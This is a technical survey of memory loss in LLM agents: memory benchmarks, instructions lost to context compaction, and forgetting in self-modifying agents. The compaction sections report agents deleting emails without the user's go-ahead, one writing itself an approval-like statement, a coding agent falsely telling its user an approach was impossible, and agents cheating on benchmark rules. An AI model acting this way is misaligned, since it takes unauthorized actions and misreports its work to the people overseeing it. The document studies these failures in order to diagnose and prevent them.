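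Li and colleagues designed the tasks to defeat similarity search, discarding 700 of 1,000 candidates because the fact too closely resembled the question. InMind therefore shows that this kind of failure exists but doesn't measure how common it is. A shop's agent would probably have less trouble with a refund, because the customer is likely to mention the refund or the lamp.

MemoryOS appears to have applied the fact twice as often as it received it, which is impossible. This is probably because a model can give the right warning without having received the fact. In one case, the agent's search did not return the allergy, but the answer still warned that macarons contain almonds, which is general knowledge. An expert reviewed 100 of the judgments about application and found 15 wrong, all in the agent's favor. Running the indirect questions without memory would show how often a model gives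 the right warning anyway.

The 38 later sessions also did not test every system equally. Li and colleagues added the fact to A-Mem's store after building it, so no later update could damage the fact. A-Mem's 100% on direct questions therefore does not show that it can preserve a fact through 38 sessions. Mem0 processed all the later sessions, so its 76.8% is better evidence of retention, but it does not show whether the missing facts were never written or were later removed.

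### Scoring the stages separately

HaluMem checks writing and updating as the conversation proceeds. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *HaluMem*, list the facts that a system should store and the changes it should make in each session. After the session, they compare the list with the system's records and ask questions. The main scores for writing and updating are:

facts stored = facts extracted correctly ÷ facts that should have been extracted

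updates made = correct updates ÷ required updates

The results below, in percent, are for HaluMem-Medium, the version MemTrace used:

| System | Facts stored | Updates made correctly | Updates missed | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1 | 62.1 | 37.5 | 67.2 |
| Supermemory | 41.5 | 16.4 | 82.5 | 54.1 |
| Mem0 | 42.9 | 25.5 | 74.0 | 53.0 |
| Memobase | 14.6 | 5.2 | 94.3 | 35.3 |

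MemOS did best, but several of the researchers also helped develop it. Mem0 and Supermemory answered about the same share of questions correctly. Mem0 made more of the required updates, which the final score alone would not show. It made wrong updates in fewer than 1% of cases, but mainly because it missed most updates, which can happen when a system never stored the original fact.

HaluMem does not score retrieval separately, and retrieval affects its score for updates. To check an update, Chen and colleagues search the store for the ten most relevant records. An update that is in the store but not among the ten records returned therefore counts as missed.

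*MemOps* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a system can answer questions about each change to its memory. Its conversations come with a record of every fact that the user introduces, changes or asks the agent to forget, along with the exact words that prove it. The questions test separate skills, such as identifying the message that caused a change, saying what the change applied to, or listing a series of changes in order. Each question is asked twice, once with the evidence directly before it, in about 2,600 tokens, and once with the evidence scattered through about 61,000 tokens.

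A system that fails with the evidence directly before the question cannot handle the change itself. If it fails only in the longer version, the surrounding text or the retrieval is to blame. These are the results for GPT-4.1-mini, in percent:

| Text given to the model | All questions | Series of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence directly before the question | 87.9 | 86.6 |
| Whole long history | 79.8 | 46.3 |
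| Retrieved sessions | 84.5 | 54.9 |
| Retrieved single messages | 61.8 | 7.3 |

The model could list changes in order when it had the evidence in one place, but rarely when it had single messages without the surrounding conversation. Similarly, Hao and colleagues report that Mem0 found the right session but often lost details and the order of events. MemTrace's analysis could count such a case as "reached".

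A full diagnosis needs evidence from both the stored records and the model's answers. MemOps relies on the answers, so it cannot show directly what is in the store. HaluMem inspects the records but provides less evidence about why a system with the right records gives a wrong answer.

### Diagnosing one failed refund

To find out why its agent could not give the amount of the refund, the shop needs the saved copies of the store and a log of what the model received. It first repeats the question five times on copies of the agent, which fails each time, so the error is probably not a matter of chance. It can then use the following table:

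| "60 euros" in the store after session 2? | Still there before the question in session 40? | In the text the model received? | Correct when given only the evidence? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Yes | Never written |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | Lost in a later update |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Stored but not retrieved |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Received, but lost among other text |
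| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Not used even when clear, or a faulty question |

Suppose the note read "Broken lamp, refund of 60 euros agreed" after session 2 and "Lamp complaint, refund agreed" by session 40. The saved copies show that the harness shortened the note after session 17. The model received the short version, which was on the right topic but lacked the amount. When the shop supplies the original messages from session 2, the agent answers "60 euros" in all five runs. The diagnosis is therefore "lost in a later update".

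There may still be a second fault at a later step. To check, the shop restores the full note in a copy of the memory store and lets the agent search as usual. The agent answers correctly in only two of five runs. In the logs of the other three, notes about other lamps fill all five search results. Stopping the harness from shortening notes would have kept the 60 euro figure in the note, but the agent would still usually have missed it.

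## Testing whether instructions survive compaction

When the shop's harness shortened the note about the lamp, the agent lost one figure. Compaction shortens a whole conversation at once, so the agent can lose many things, including instructions about how to work. For example, the shop's owner might start a long session by asking the agent to go through old complaints and suggest refunds, but not to pay any without approval. If the summary mentions the refunds but leaves out the need for approval, the agent may pay them without asking.

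A typical harness compacts the history when its token count passes a threshold, often 90 to 95% of the context window. According to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), compaction removes 90 to 99% of the tokens, and the summarizing model may keep different information each time.

This makes lag in tokens misleading. If the harness compacts at 100,000 tokens, the owner's first message is still there word for word at 99,000 tokens and may be gone at 101,000. An instruction given at 98,000 tokens may disappear only 3,000 tokens later. It is better to test just before and just after each compaction, and to count lag in compactions.

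Each test checks whether the summary contains the instruction and whether the agent follows it. Checking the summary alone is not enough. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, describe a coding agent that had worked out how to do exactly what its user asked. After compaction, it built a workaround instead and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible. They restarted the session many times from just before the compaction. With compaction switched off, the agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs, but with the harness's usual summary it often did not. The agent had stated its decision only in its private reasoning, which the summarizing model never saw, so checking the summary for the user's instructions would not have revealed the loss.

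### An inbox before and after compaction

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested both parts with an email agent. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, had to review 460 emails and suggest which to delete. The user added, "don't act until I tell you to." The inbox was about 157,000 tokens long, but the harness compacted the history at 100,000 tokens, before the agent could have read every email. The agent then continued from the summary and a message such as "Keep going", which did not authorize any deletion.

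There were 20 summaries, and Wang and colleagues continued each one with five different phrases, which makes 100 sessions:

| | Sessions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Agent deleted emails before compaction | 0 |
| Summary still contained the instruction | 25 |
| Agent deleted emails after compaction | 30 |
| Agent deleted emails after compaction, with the instruction restated | 13 |

The 25 sessions whose summary kept the instruction come from only five summaries, so the 25% survival rate is a rough estimate. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summary lacked the instruction (37%). It deleted nothing in the other 47 sessions without the instruction, so a test of behavior alone would have missed the loss in those sessions.

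Restating the instruction gives the best evidence about what caused the violations. The restated sessions started from the same summaries and inbox, and the only planned difference was one added sentence in the first new message. Adding it led to a net reduction of 17 violations, which is more than half. The sentence was more prominent there than it would have been in a summary, so it might have helped even where the summary had kept the instruction. But only two violations came from such sessions, so at least 15 of the net reduction must come from sessions where the instruction was missing.

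The remaining 13 sessions need another explanation. In one, the agent wrote its own approval-like statement and deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, and it eventually deleted eight emails. One possible cause is that the summary changed information as well as omitting it. In an example that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them. Woolford and Suzuki cite other work in which summaries contained false approvals that led to unauthorized actions. Even when the rule is restated, the agent then also has a summary that conflicts with it.

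The agent might also have deleted some emails without compaction. Before compaction it was still reading the inbox, and it may have become more likely to delete emails as it neared the end. Wang and colleagues did not continue the same sessions with the full history, so the experiment cannot separate this effect from that of compaction.

### Which instructions disappear

Inbox cleaning is one task with one instruction. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, looked at 44 real sessions between users and coding agents. They used an LLM to list the 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction, and another LLM call to check whether the next summary kept each one. About 81% survived, or 75.5% according to a second judge from a different model family. The loss depended heavily on the kind of constraint:

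| Kind of constraint | Example | Lost in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Feature requirement | "Show a warning if the upload fails" | 6.2% |
| Process instruction | "Pause for review after each phase" | 35.9% |
| Limit on scope | "Don't touch the payment code" | 36.8% |

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps the information it needs to continue the task. It can't build the upload page without the information about the warning, but it can continue without the instruction to pause. The second judge found the same gap, although it ranked process instructions and limits on scope in the opposite order.

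Survival was far lower in Wang and colleagues' larger tests, averaging 17%. They inserted instructions such as "use metric units" into histories of about 100,000 tokens, normally in the first message. Most of their summaries came from fairly small open models, and the instructions were largely unrelated to the surrounding work. Results also varied with the history and the summarizing prompt. GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of instructions with one combination and 6.7% with another, so each survival rate applies to a particular model, prompt and kind of session.

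An instruction's distance from the compaction also affects whether it survives. With one model and prompt, 36% of instructions at the start of the history survived, compared with 57% in the middle and 80% at the end. Researchers should therefore record where the instruction was in the history when compaction happened and how many compactions followed.

*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes exact values and exceptions, like the 60 euros in the shop's note, as the first facts lost in compaction. But a customer who asks about the refund gives the agent a reason to look for the amount. In a small experiment in *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), a model recalled about 95% of facts when it could search an archive of the original text, and 33 to 56% when each summary overwrote the last. An archive may help less with instructions, because a customer who asks for money does not mention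 the owner's rule about approval, so nothing prompts the agent to search for it.

### Why benchmark scores can stay the same

Salle and colleagues also ran coding agents on three long benchmarks, in which the agents reproduced research papers, rebuilt programs from scratch or trained small models. They varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Raising the threshold cut GPT-5.4's average number of compactions from about 15 per run to two, but had no clear effect on its scores or those of Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, did worse at reproducing research papers when the threshold was low.

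Scores can stay steady after compaction because these benchmarks have a fixed goal and a file system. The agent saves its code as it works, so after a compaction it can read the files to see what it has built and what is missing. Nobody changes the instructions during the task. In a real session, the owner may add an instruction partway through, such as "leave the warranty cases to me", and that instruction exists only in the conversation.

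ProgramBench, the benchmark for rebuilding programs, does have such rules. Its first message forbids copying the original program, using the internet and submitting work that is not original. The main score counts how many tests the finished program passes, so an agent that downloads the original code can score very well. Salle and colleagues gave rule-breaking runs on ProgramBench and the model-training benchmark a score of zero. The adjusted scores fell as compactions increased, while the ordinary scores stayed flat. However, runs with more compactions are also longer, which gives the agent more time to cheat.

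It is harder to show that the lost rules caused the cheating. In 10 of Claude Opus 4.6's 12 rule-breaking runs, the first violation came before any compaction. In the real coding sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again (29%), compared with 26 of 137 preserved ones (19%). That difference could easily be due to chance, and half of the dropped constraints never became relevant again.

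*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found a much clearer link by making the rule relevant every time. The agent first received a rule, such as not emailing anyone outside the company, and after compaction it received a request that would break the rule. The agent complied with the request 38% of the time when the rule was missing from the summary, and never when it was included. Because every test planted such a request, the results show the effect of losing a rule but not how often a lost rule matters in practice, which natural sessions can show.

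### Survival over several rounds

A long session may go through many compactions. Each new summary is normally based on the previous one, so losses compound, as they did for the refund line in the memory folder.

In the real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues measured only one round of compaction, which kept 81% of all instructions and 64.1% of process instructions. If each round independently kept the same shares, about 35% of all instructions (0.81⁵) and 11% of process instructions (0.641⁵) would be left after five rounds.

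Two other experiments tracked the losses over several rounds of compaction. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) repeatedly halved 20 instruction files that developers had written for their agents. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the compaction command in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In the ProgramBench experiment, Salle and colleagues checked each summary for the three rules against cheating.

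| | Kept after one round | Expected later, if independent | Measured later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules in instruction files | 53% | 4% after five rounds | 10% after five rounds |
| ProgramBench rules | 69% | 3% after ten rounds | 36% after ten rounds |

Both groups lost instructions more slowly than independence predicts, probably because some instructions are easier to keep than others. Suppose half of them have a 95% chance of surviving each round and the other half 67%. The average is 81%, but after five rounds 45% are left instead of 35%, because the survivors are mostly the easy ones. Losses also varied by model, with ProgramBench summaries lacking an average of 0.51 of the three rules for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Pooling the models makes survival look steadier than it is for either one. GPT-5.3-Codex also compacted far more often, so it has more weight in the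 later rounds.

The chance of losing an instruction can also rise with each summary. A first summary may turn "don't pay any refund without my approval" into "owner prefers to review refunds", which the next summary may drop as a minor preference. The rule also moves further from the user's words and shares space with a growing list of completed work. A lost instruction can return, however, if the user repeats it or the agent rereads a file that contains it. A researcher should therefore check every summary instead of calculating later survival from the first.

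### Keeping labeled rules unchanged

Zerhoudi and colleagues also tested whether safety rules survive if the software doesn't let a model rewrite them. A classifier first labels each line as a rule, a procedure, a belief, a preference or a past event. The software then copies the rules and procedures unchanged and shortens or drops the rest. After five rounds, 96% of the rules remained, compared with 10% for ordinary summaries. Both methods had the same amount of space, which suggests that most of the loss comes from treating rules like other text.

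The 96% score is partly a result of how it is measured, because it counts only rules that the classifier labeled, and the software copies exactly those. A rule the classifier misses doesn't count as a loss. In a separate test, the classifier that Zerhoudi and colleagues recommend recognized 90% of rules phrased as statements, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". Scoring against an independent list of rules, written by people before the test, would include the missed ones.

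Automatic scoring can also overstate how many rules ordinary summaries preserve. It checked for the key words of each rule, so "no refunds" might pass for "no refunds without approval". Under human judgment, the share of preserved rules fell from 64% to 41% for a simple method that keeps only the start of the text, and from 91% to 86% for the labeled rules. The experiment could also undercount preserved rules, because it cut off any summary that exceeded its token limit before scoring it. A rule near the end could then count as lost even though the model had kept it.

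### Comparing paired runs

Success on the whole task can't show whether one particular compaction did harm. As *Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?* (2026) points out, that requires knowing what would have happened without it. The shop can find out by running copies of the agent saved just before compaction. One copy keeps the full history, as in the full-history baseline for facts. The others continue from a summary, with and without the owner's instruction. The probe is a customer who asks for an overdue refund that the owner has not approved. These are invented results:

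| What the agent receives | Pays without approval |
|---|---|
| Full history | 2% |
| Summary with the instruction | 10% |
| Same summary without the instruction | 45% |

Removing the instruction raises the rate of payment without approval by 35 points, from 10% to 45%. The other 8 points of the increase over the full history come from everything else that compaction changed, such as a summary that makes payment sound like the next step. If the harness's own summaries leave out the instruction 60% of the time, the agent would pay without approval in about 31% of normal sessions (0.6 × 45 + 0.4 × 10). That rate would be 29 points higher than with the full history, with 21 points coming from the missing instruction and 8 from the other changes.

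Chen ran a comparison like this with GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule 0% of the time with the full 5,900-token history, 60% with a summary that lacked the rule, and 0% when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. The missing rule explains the whole effect here, unlike in the inbox experiment.

The shop should write at least 20 summaries of the same history, because a single summary might keep the instruction by luck. For each summary, it should make two versions that differ only in whether they include the owner's sentence. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, models followed an instruction 73.4% of the time when it was somewhere in the full history and 99.7% when it came right after the summary. Adding the owner's sentence at the end of the summary would therefore make the agent look more obedient than it was before compaction. It is fairer to put the sentence where the summary lists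 the user's other requests.

The full-history copy also needs room in the context window to continue, so the shop can compact at 100,000 tokens and use a model whose window is several times that long.

It also helps to run the agent on a history in which the owner never gave the instruction, because some rules match what a model would do anyway, and losing them changes little. In Chen's tests, compaction raised violations by 50 points for company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for rules such as not deleting a production database. The shop should also include refunds the owner has approved, because an agent that never pays anyone would otherwise score perfectly.

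If violations rise, the shop can swap summaries between models to see whether the model that writes the summary or the one that acts on it causes them. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of Chen's tests when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. It had seemed reliable mainly because its own summaries included the rules.

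## Finding what was overwritten when an agent gets worse at old tasks

Swapping parts also helps diagnose an agent that changes itself. Suppose the shop lets its agent learn from a month of warranty claims. The agent adds notes to its memory, rewrites its skills and revises its workflow (the order of steps it follows for each request). The shop also trains the model on the best conversations. The agent's score on refunds then falls from 80% to 56%.

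To locate the loss, the shop needs copies of the weights, skills, workflow and memory from before that month. It restores one part at a time, leaves the others as they are now, and reruns the same refund tasks. These are invented results:

| Restored to the old version | Refunds score (%) | Points recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56 | – |
| Weights | 58 | 2 |
| Skills | 68 | 12 |
| Workflow | 57 | 1 |
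| Memory | 56 | 0 |
| Skills and workflow | 78 | 22 |
| All four | 80 | 24 |

Restoring the old skills alone recovers 13 points, half of the loss. Restoring the old workflow alone seems to make no difference, but restoring both recovers 22 points. This can happen if the old workflow calls a skill that the agent has since deleted, so the workflow helps only when that skill is restored too.

The reverse test can reveal such a dependence. The shop puts one new part into the old agent and checks whether the score falls. If the new workflow lowers it from 80% to 70%, that workflow does harm, even though restoring the old one to the current agent hardly helped. Four parts give 16 combinations, so the shop can test them all if the refund tasks take little time and compute. It should also rerun the warranty tasks, since restoring an old part removes whatever the agent has since learned in that part.

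The model and its harness can depend on each other in the same way. In *SEAGym*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) let agents revise their own harness while running on one model, then moved the harness to another. A harness developed with DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised a GLM model's score by 7.3 points but lowered GPT-5.4's by 3.6. One developed with GPT-5.4 raised that model's score by 5.5 points and lowered the GLM model's by 7.3. There were only 55 test tasks, so each difference amounts to two to four tasks. Still, a score may drop after a model upgrade because the old harness doesn't suit the new model, even if neither has become worse.

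Saved copies also show when a loss occurred. In the main SEAGym run, an agent went through 80 tasks five times and revised its harness as it went. The researchers later tested the saved versions on the same 80 tasks. The first version solved 34, the version after the fourth pass solved 6, and the last solved 43. The drop to 6 came mostly from a bug the agent had introduced into the code that builds its messages to the model. The bug caused many tasks to end in errors, and they recovered together when the agent fixed it. The last version solved 13 tasks that the first had failed, but failed four that the first had solved, for a net gain of nine.

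A single edit can make an agent fail at an old task. *Self-Regression-Test* (2026) gives the examples of a skill whose trigger becomes too narrow for an older use, and a replacement tool that returns a similar-looking answer in different units. If the harness saves a copy after every edit, a researcher can find the harmful one by testing the middle copy, then the middle of whichever half contains the drop, and so on. This takes about seven tests for a hundred edits. The search can fail if the damage comes and goes, as it did in SEAGym.

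### Restoring lost passages of a skill

A researcher can also restore individual pieces within one part of an agent. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had six models rewrite expert-written skills. Each model received only the skill and a one-sentence topic, was told to find problems and improve the skill, and repeated this 30 times. Agents running on the same models then used the rewritten skills. On SkillsBench, a set of 87 practical tasks, the average success rate was 7.1 points lower after one rewrite and 14.6 points lower after 30.

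To find out which lost passages mattered, Guo and colleagues asked each model to write ten skills of its own from the topic alone. They then divided the passages missing from the rewritten skills into those that at least one of the ten contained and those that none contained. They restored each group separately, then both together:

| Benchmark | Original skill (%) | After 30 rewrites (%) | Passages the model also wrote restored (%) | Passages it never wrote restored (%) | Both restored (%) |
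|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 40.2 | 25.7 | 30.1 | 34.5 | 35.8 |
| LogicBench (logic questions) | 86.2 | 71.4 | 75.0 | 80.4 | 80.6 |
| MedCalc-Bench (medical calculations) | 89.7 | 78.7 | 80.0 | 83.1 | 84.4 |

On SkillsBench, the two groups recover 4.4 and 8.8 points separately but only about 10 together, less than the sum of 13.2. The gains also overlap on LogicBench, probably because either group alone is enough to rescue some of the tasks. On MedCalc-Bench, the gains add up exactly. The overlap on the first two benchmarks is the opposite of the shop's case, where the old skills and the old workflow depended on each other.

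With all the lost passages restored, the agents still scored about four points below the original on SkillsBench. The restored skills still contained text the models had added, and some passages were at the end because their old positions no longer existed. Restoring passages therefore doesn't always recreate the old version, so the experiment should also test the whole original file.

Averaged over the three benchmarks, 84.2% of the passages that appeared in all ten of a model's own skills survived the 30 rewrites, compared with 23.1% of those that appeared in none. The shop's own unusual rules therefore make better probes than usual refund practice, which would test the knowledge least likely to disappear.

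### Losses in each of the four parts

Yu and colleagues, who gave these losses the name "capability erosion", studied all four parts in separate experiments. Each experiment changed only one part, so there was no doubt about where any loss lay, but also no way to see how the parts interact. In each one, an agent adapted to new tasks either freely or with some protection for what it already had. The table gives average success on old tasks in percent, for one of the two models tested or, for memory, for both together:

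| Part that changed | Old tasks | Before adapting | After, unprotected | After, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow (GPT-5.1) | Simple customer service | – | 41.8 | 52.8 |
| Skills (GPT-4o mini) | Algebra | – | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| Weights (Llama 3.2 3B) | Anatomy | – | 68.9 | 70.3 |
| Memory (two models) | Three areas of mathematics | 83.9 | 81.6 | 83.3 |

The workflow result has the largest gap, 11 points, but it doesn't measure forgetting because the starting score is missing. Both agents started from a workflow built on simple tasks and then adapted to hard ones, and neither the text nor the tables give that first workflow's score on the simple tasks. Both agents forgot if that score was 60%, but if it was 42%, the unprotected agent forgot nothing and the protected one improved. The protected agent also did better on the hard tasks, with 33.4% against 23.9%, so protection may have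 produced a better workflow overall. The gap on the simple tasks is also only eight tasks, since the published percentages correspond to 27 and 35 successes out of 68 (14 airline, 30 retail and 24 telecom).

The unprotected workflow grew longer as the agent added checks after failing hard tasks. Some of these checks could reject an unusual but valid action and end a task early. A researcher could test this explanation by removing the checks one at a time and rerunning the simple tasks.

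Yu and colleagues' graphs for skills and weights show scores on the first subject falling as unprotected agents moved on to others. Only the memory experiment gives numerical scores for both before and after. In that experiment, new notes on geometry lowered the score on the older subjects by 2.3 points, and protecting notes that had repeatedly proved useful reduced the loss to less than one point. The model did not change, so the new notes must have displaced the old ones or competed with them.

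### Why the curvature argument suits weights

Yu and colleagues explain all four losses with one argument. Suppose training has brought the error on old tasks to a minimum, like a ball at the bottom of a valley. A small step for the sake of a new task then raises the old error by approximately

rise in old error ≈ ½ × η² × gᵀHg

Here g is the gradient of the error on the new task, η is the size of the step against it, and H describes how sharply the old error curves upward in each direction. The old error's slope is zero at its minimum, so the rise in old error comes only from the curvature. For a step of length 0.1 in a direction where the curvature is 10, the rise is ½ × 10 × 0.1² = 0.05. Where the curvature is 0.1, the same step raises the old error by only 0.0005. An update therefore harms the old tasks if it moves the weights in a direction where the old error curves sharply.

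The argument holds only if the error varies smoothly, which it does for small changes to weights but not for edits to notes or code. Deleting "not" from "do not pay without approval" is a tiny edit with a large effect, while rewording a whole file may have no effect. Text edits also can't be made arbitrarily small, so an agent can't use them to test whether a slight change starts to raise the error. The SEAGym collapse came from a fault in code, not from a long drift in a bad direction. That agent also later solved 13 tasks it had originally failed, so its error on old tasks was not at a minimum when it started.

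These results give some support to calling all such losses catastrophic forgetting. Rerunning old tasks before accepting an update guards against the loss in any part of the agent, and a drop from 34 solved tasks to 6 is as large as many losses in neural networks.

The case against using "catastrophic forgetting" for a loss in any of the four parts is stronger. A researcher can restore one passage of a skill but not one fact in the weights, because each weight contributes to many facts. The losses are also often small. A drop of 2.3 points is very different from the loss in the 1989 network, whose correct answers fell to zero. A report is more useful if it names the part that was overwritten and gives the score after restoring it than if it uses the same term for all four.

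### Knowledge that is hidden rather than erased

If restoring the old weights brings the score back, training caused the loss. But the restoration does not show whether the newer weights still contain the knowledge. Three tests can help to find out:

| Test on the newer weights | If the knowledge is hidden | If it is erased |
|---|---|---|
| Ask in other ways | Some wordings get the right answer | All wordings fail |
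| Retrain briefly on some old examples, then test on others | The other examples recover too | The others stay wrong |
| Relearn the lost facts | Faster than a model that never knew them | No faster |

Rephrasing the prompt takes the least effort, but if the agent still fails, that is only weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, because the researcher may not have tried the right wording. Retraining is more systematic, as long as the training examples don't contain the test answers.

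Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, ran such a test with invented biographies. Their model first read biographies of 100,000 people and then learned to answer questions about them, such as someone's date of birth. Next, it learned facts about 20,000 new people. Its accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 of the 62,500 training steps for the new people.

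The researchers then briefly retrained saved copies of the model on questions about half of the original people and tested each copy on the other half. A model that had never read about the second half would score close to zero, since nobody can infer one person's date of birth from another's. The copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and even the copy from the end of training scored 96%. The model had kept the facts but lost the ability to apply them to this kind of question, which the researchers call a loss of "task alignment".

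They report a similar recovery for safety training, but the evidence is weaker. Ten examples that taught a Llama 2 chat model to be absolutely obedient reduced its score for refusing harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Ten examples of refusals then brought it back to about 99%. But refusing is a general habit, and ten examples might teach much of it even to a model that never had safety training. Without testing such a model, we can't tell whether the ten refusals restored the original safety training or taught the model to refuse again from scratch.

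Relearning speed has the same weakness unless the researcher includes a model that never knew the material. Suppliers rarely provide a matching model like this, but the researcher can create one by using invented facts. The researcher trains one copy of the model on facts P and another on facts Q, gives both the same new training, and then teaches P to both. If the first copy needs 40 steps and the second needs 160, the first has saved 120 of 160 steps, or 75%. This is Ebbinghaus's measure with a separate learner as the baseline. Comparing the first copy with its own first attempt at P would be less reliable, because the training in between may have made it faster at learning anything.

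### A collapse that reverses without old data

Zheng and colleagues needed old examples to bring the facts back. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found a case in which continued training on new facts was enough, which they describe in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*. They split the possible answers to each type of question, such as the cities that could be someone's hometown, into two lists. The model learned about two groups of people, group A, whose answers came from the first list, and group B, whose answers came from the second. It then learned about new people whose answers all came from the second list.

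Recall of group A collapsed before the model had learned much about the new people. It partly recovered as the model learned about the new people, even though group A never appeared in training again. It then slowly declined. When the new answers came from both lists, recall of both groups declined slowly from the start, with no collapse.

Palit and colleagues explain the collapse with a small network in which each question produces an internal state, a list of numbers from which the network reads the answer. Training on new facts changes the state h of an old fact a at a rate of

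dhₐ/dt = −(1/n) × Σ (k_b · kₐ) × δ_b

The sum runs over the n new facts. The term k_b · kₐ measures how similar the inputs for a new fact b and the old fact a are, and δ_b is the error signal that training tries to reduce for b. Questions about hometowns all resemble each other, so much of the similarity is the same for every pair. If α is this shared part and δ̄ the average error signal, the formula becomes approximately

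dhₐ/dt ≈ −α × δ̄

The right-hand side doesn't depend on which old fact a is, so all the old states move together. They move toward the second list because the new answers are all on it. Group A's answers are on the first list, so they lose to answers on the second list, even though the differences between the old states have hardly changed. The approximation omits small changes specific to each fact, which accumulate as training continues and cause the lasting erosion.

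The recovery comes from normalization, which rescales each state to a fixed length. Suppose an old state has a shared part of 0 and an individual part of 1. If the shared part grows to 3, rescaling the state to length 1 reduces the individual part to 0.32, too little to pick out the right city. The same happens to the new people's states. Once the model has learned who comes from which city, it needs the individual parts of these new states, so training shrinks the shared part. If that falls to 0.5, the individual part of the old state rises back to 0.89.

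Palit and colleagues confirmed the explanation in a transformer, the type of network used for LLMs. Subtracting the shared change from the model's scores for each possible answer removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. They then trained OLMo 2 1B, a small pretrained language model, on new facts about invented people in one run and real products in another. Recall of old facts collapsed in both runs but recovered only in the one with invented people. A product's type gives a hint about its manufacturer, so the shared change stays useful and training does not reverse it.

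Even with the products, most of the old facts were still in the model. Removing a single direction from the change in each weight matrix brought most of them back, while removing a random direction of the same size did nothing. So a score that never recovers during training doesn't prove that the facts were erased. The evidence comes from only one pretrained model, and the invented people and real products may also differ in other ways.

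### Fast changes in output and slow changes inside

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how long hidden knowledge lasts. They trained a model on an artificial grammar with several rules for expressing the same thing, then on text that used only some of those rules. The model soon stopped using the omitted rules in its output, but could still interpret them in its input. It lost this ability only after many times more training.

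The two losses also depended differently on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Call it η. If t steps all point in the same direction, the weights move a distance of about η × t. If the steps point in random directions, they partly cancel, and the distance is about η × √t. The number of steps needed to cover a distance D is therefore

- D/η for consistent steps
- (D/η)² for random steps

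Luo and colleagues found that halving the learning rate doubled the time it took for the dropped rules to disappear from the model's output and quadrupled the time it took for them to fade from its internal representations. The new training actively suppressed the rules in the output, while random variation between batches of training text gradually wore away the underlying knowledge.

The researchers found a similar separation in a model trained on English and French and then on English alone. It almost stopped writing French before the 100th step, but its representation of French text deteriorated only after that point. When French came back into the training text early, the model recovered it immediately, even though it had already stopped writing French. Once the representation had deteriorated, relearning was much weaker. In larger models for writing code, the researchers saw the separation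 only in some cases.

English was the right output for the new training, so the model's failure to write French isn't a fault in itself. But a researcher who tested only the model's output would conclude after 100 steps that the model had lost its French, and would miss the point when it actually began to lose it.

### Repeated edits and reworded questions

Testing each fact with a single wording can also make retention look better than it is. In *ForgetBench*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested knowledge editing, which changes selected facts in a model's weights without full retraining. They made up to 500 edits in a row, such as giving an invented person a new age, and after every ten they asked about all the earlier ones. A fact's age is the number of edits made since that fact was changed.

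The method AlphaEdit had by far the best recall on these simple facts. The table shows its results with three models, with recall as an average over all earlier edits:

| Model | Recall with the original question (%) | Change when reworded (points) | Half-life (edits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.3 | −16.1 | 236 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.5 | −55.9 | 452 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 97.9 | −93.0 | More than 500 |

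DeepSeek-R1 retains its edits best as measured by half-life, but its accuracy is 93 points lower on reworded questions than on the originals, so it can be at most 7% on the reworded ones. The edits seem to have tied the answer to one wording. Llama 3.1 had the lowest recall of the three models but was the most useful for questions phrased differently. Retention curves for knowledge in the weights should therefore cover several wordings, including at least one that never appeared in training.

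*ForgetBench* also measures how often a correct answer remains correct at the next test. The method MEMIT reached 98.8% on this measure with DeepSeek-R1, the highest value for simple facts, but the edited model recalled only 3.4% of the earlier edits, so it had few correct answers to lose.

Some curves did not fall steadily. With Qwen2.5, recall on multiple-choice questions about relations between people and things rose slightly overall as the edits aged, for both AlphaEdit and another method, UltraEdit. The half-life in *ForgetBench* is the first age at which the smoothed curve drops to half its starting value, so a later recovery would not change it. These results come from direct edits to the weights, and ordinary training on an agent's experience may produce different curves.

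### How often to test during an update

Continual learning researchers had found large temporary losses before the work on LLMs. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested image classifiers after every training step instead of only at the end of each task. While learning a new task, the networks were also trained on some stored examples of old ones. Even so, accuracy on old tasks dropped sharply at the start of each new task and then partly recovered, a pattern the researchers call the "stability gap".

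In a sequence of 20 tasks, average accuracy at the end was 32.9%, but the lowest accuracy that each old task reached along the way averaged 0.5%. With tests every 1,000 steps, that average appeared to be 3.6%, because the deepest drops happened between tests.

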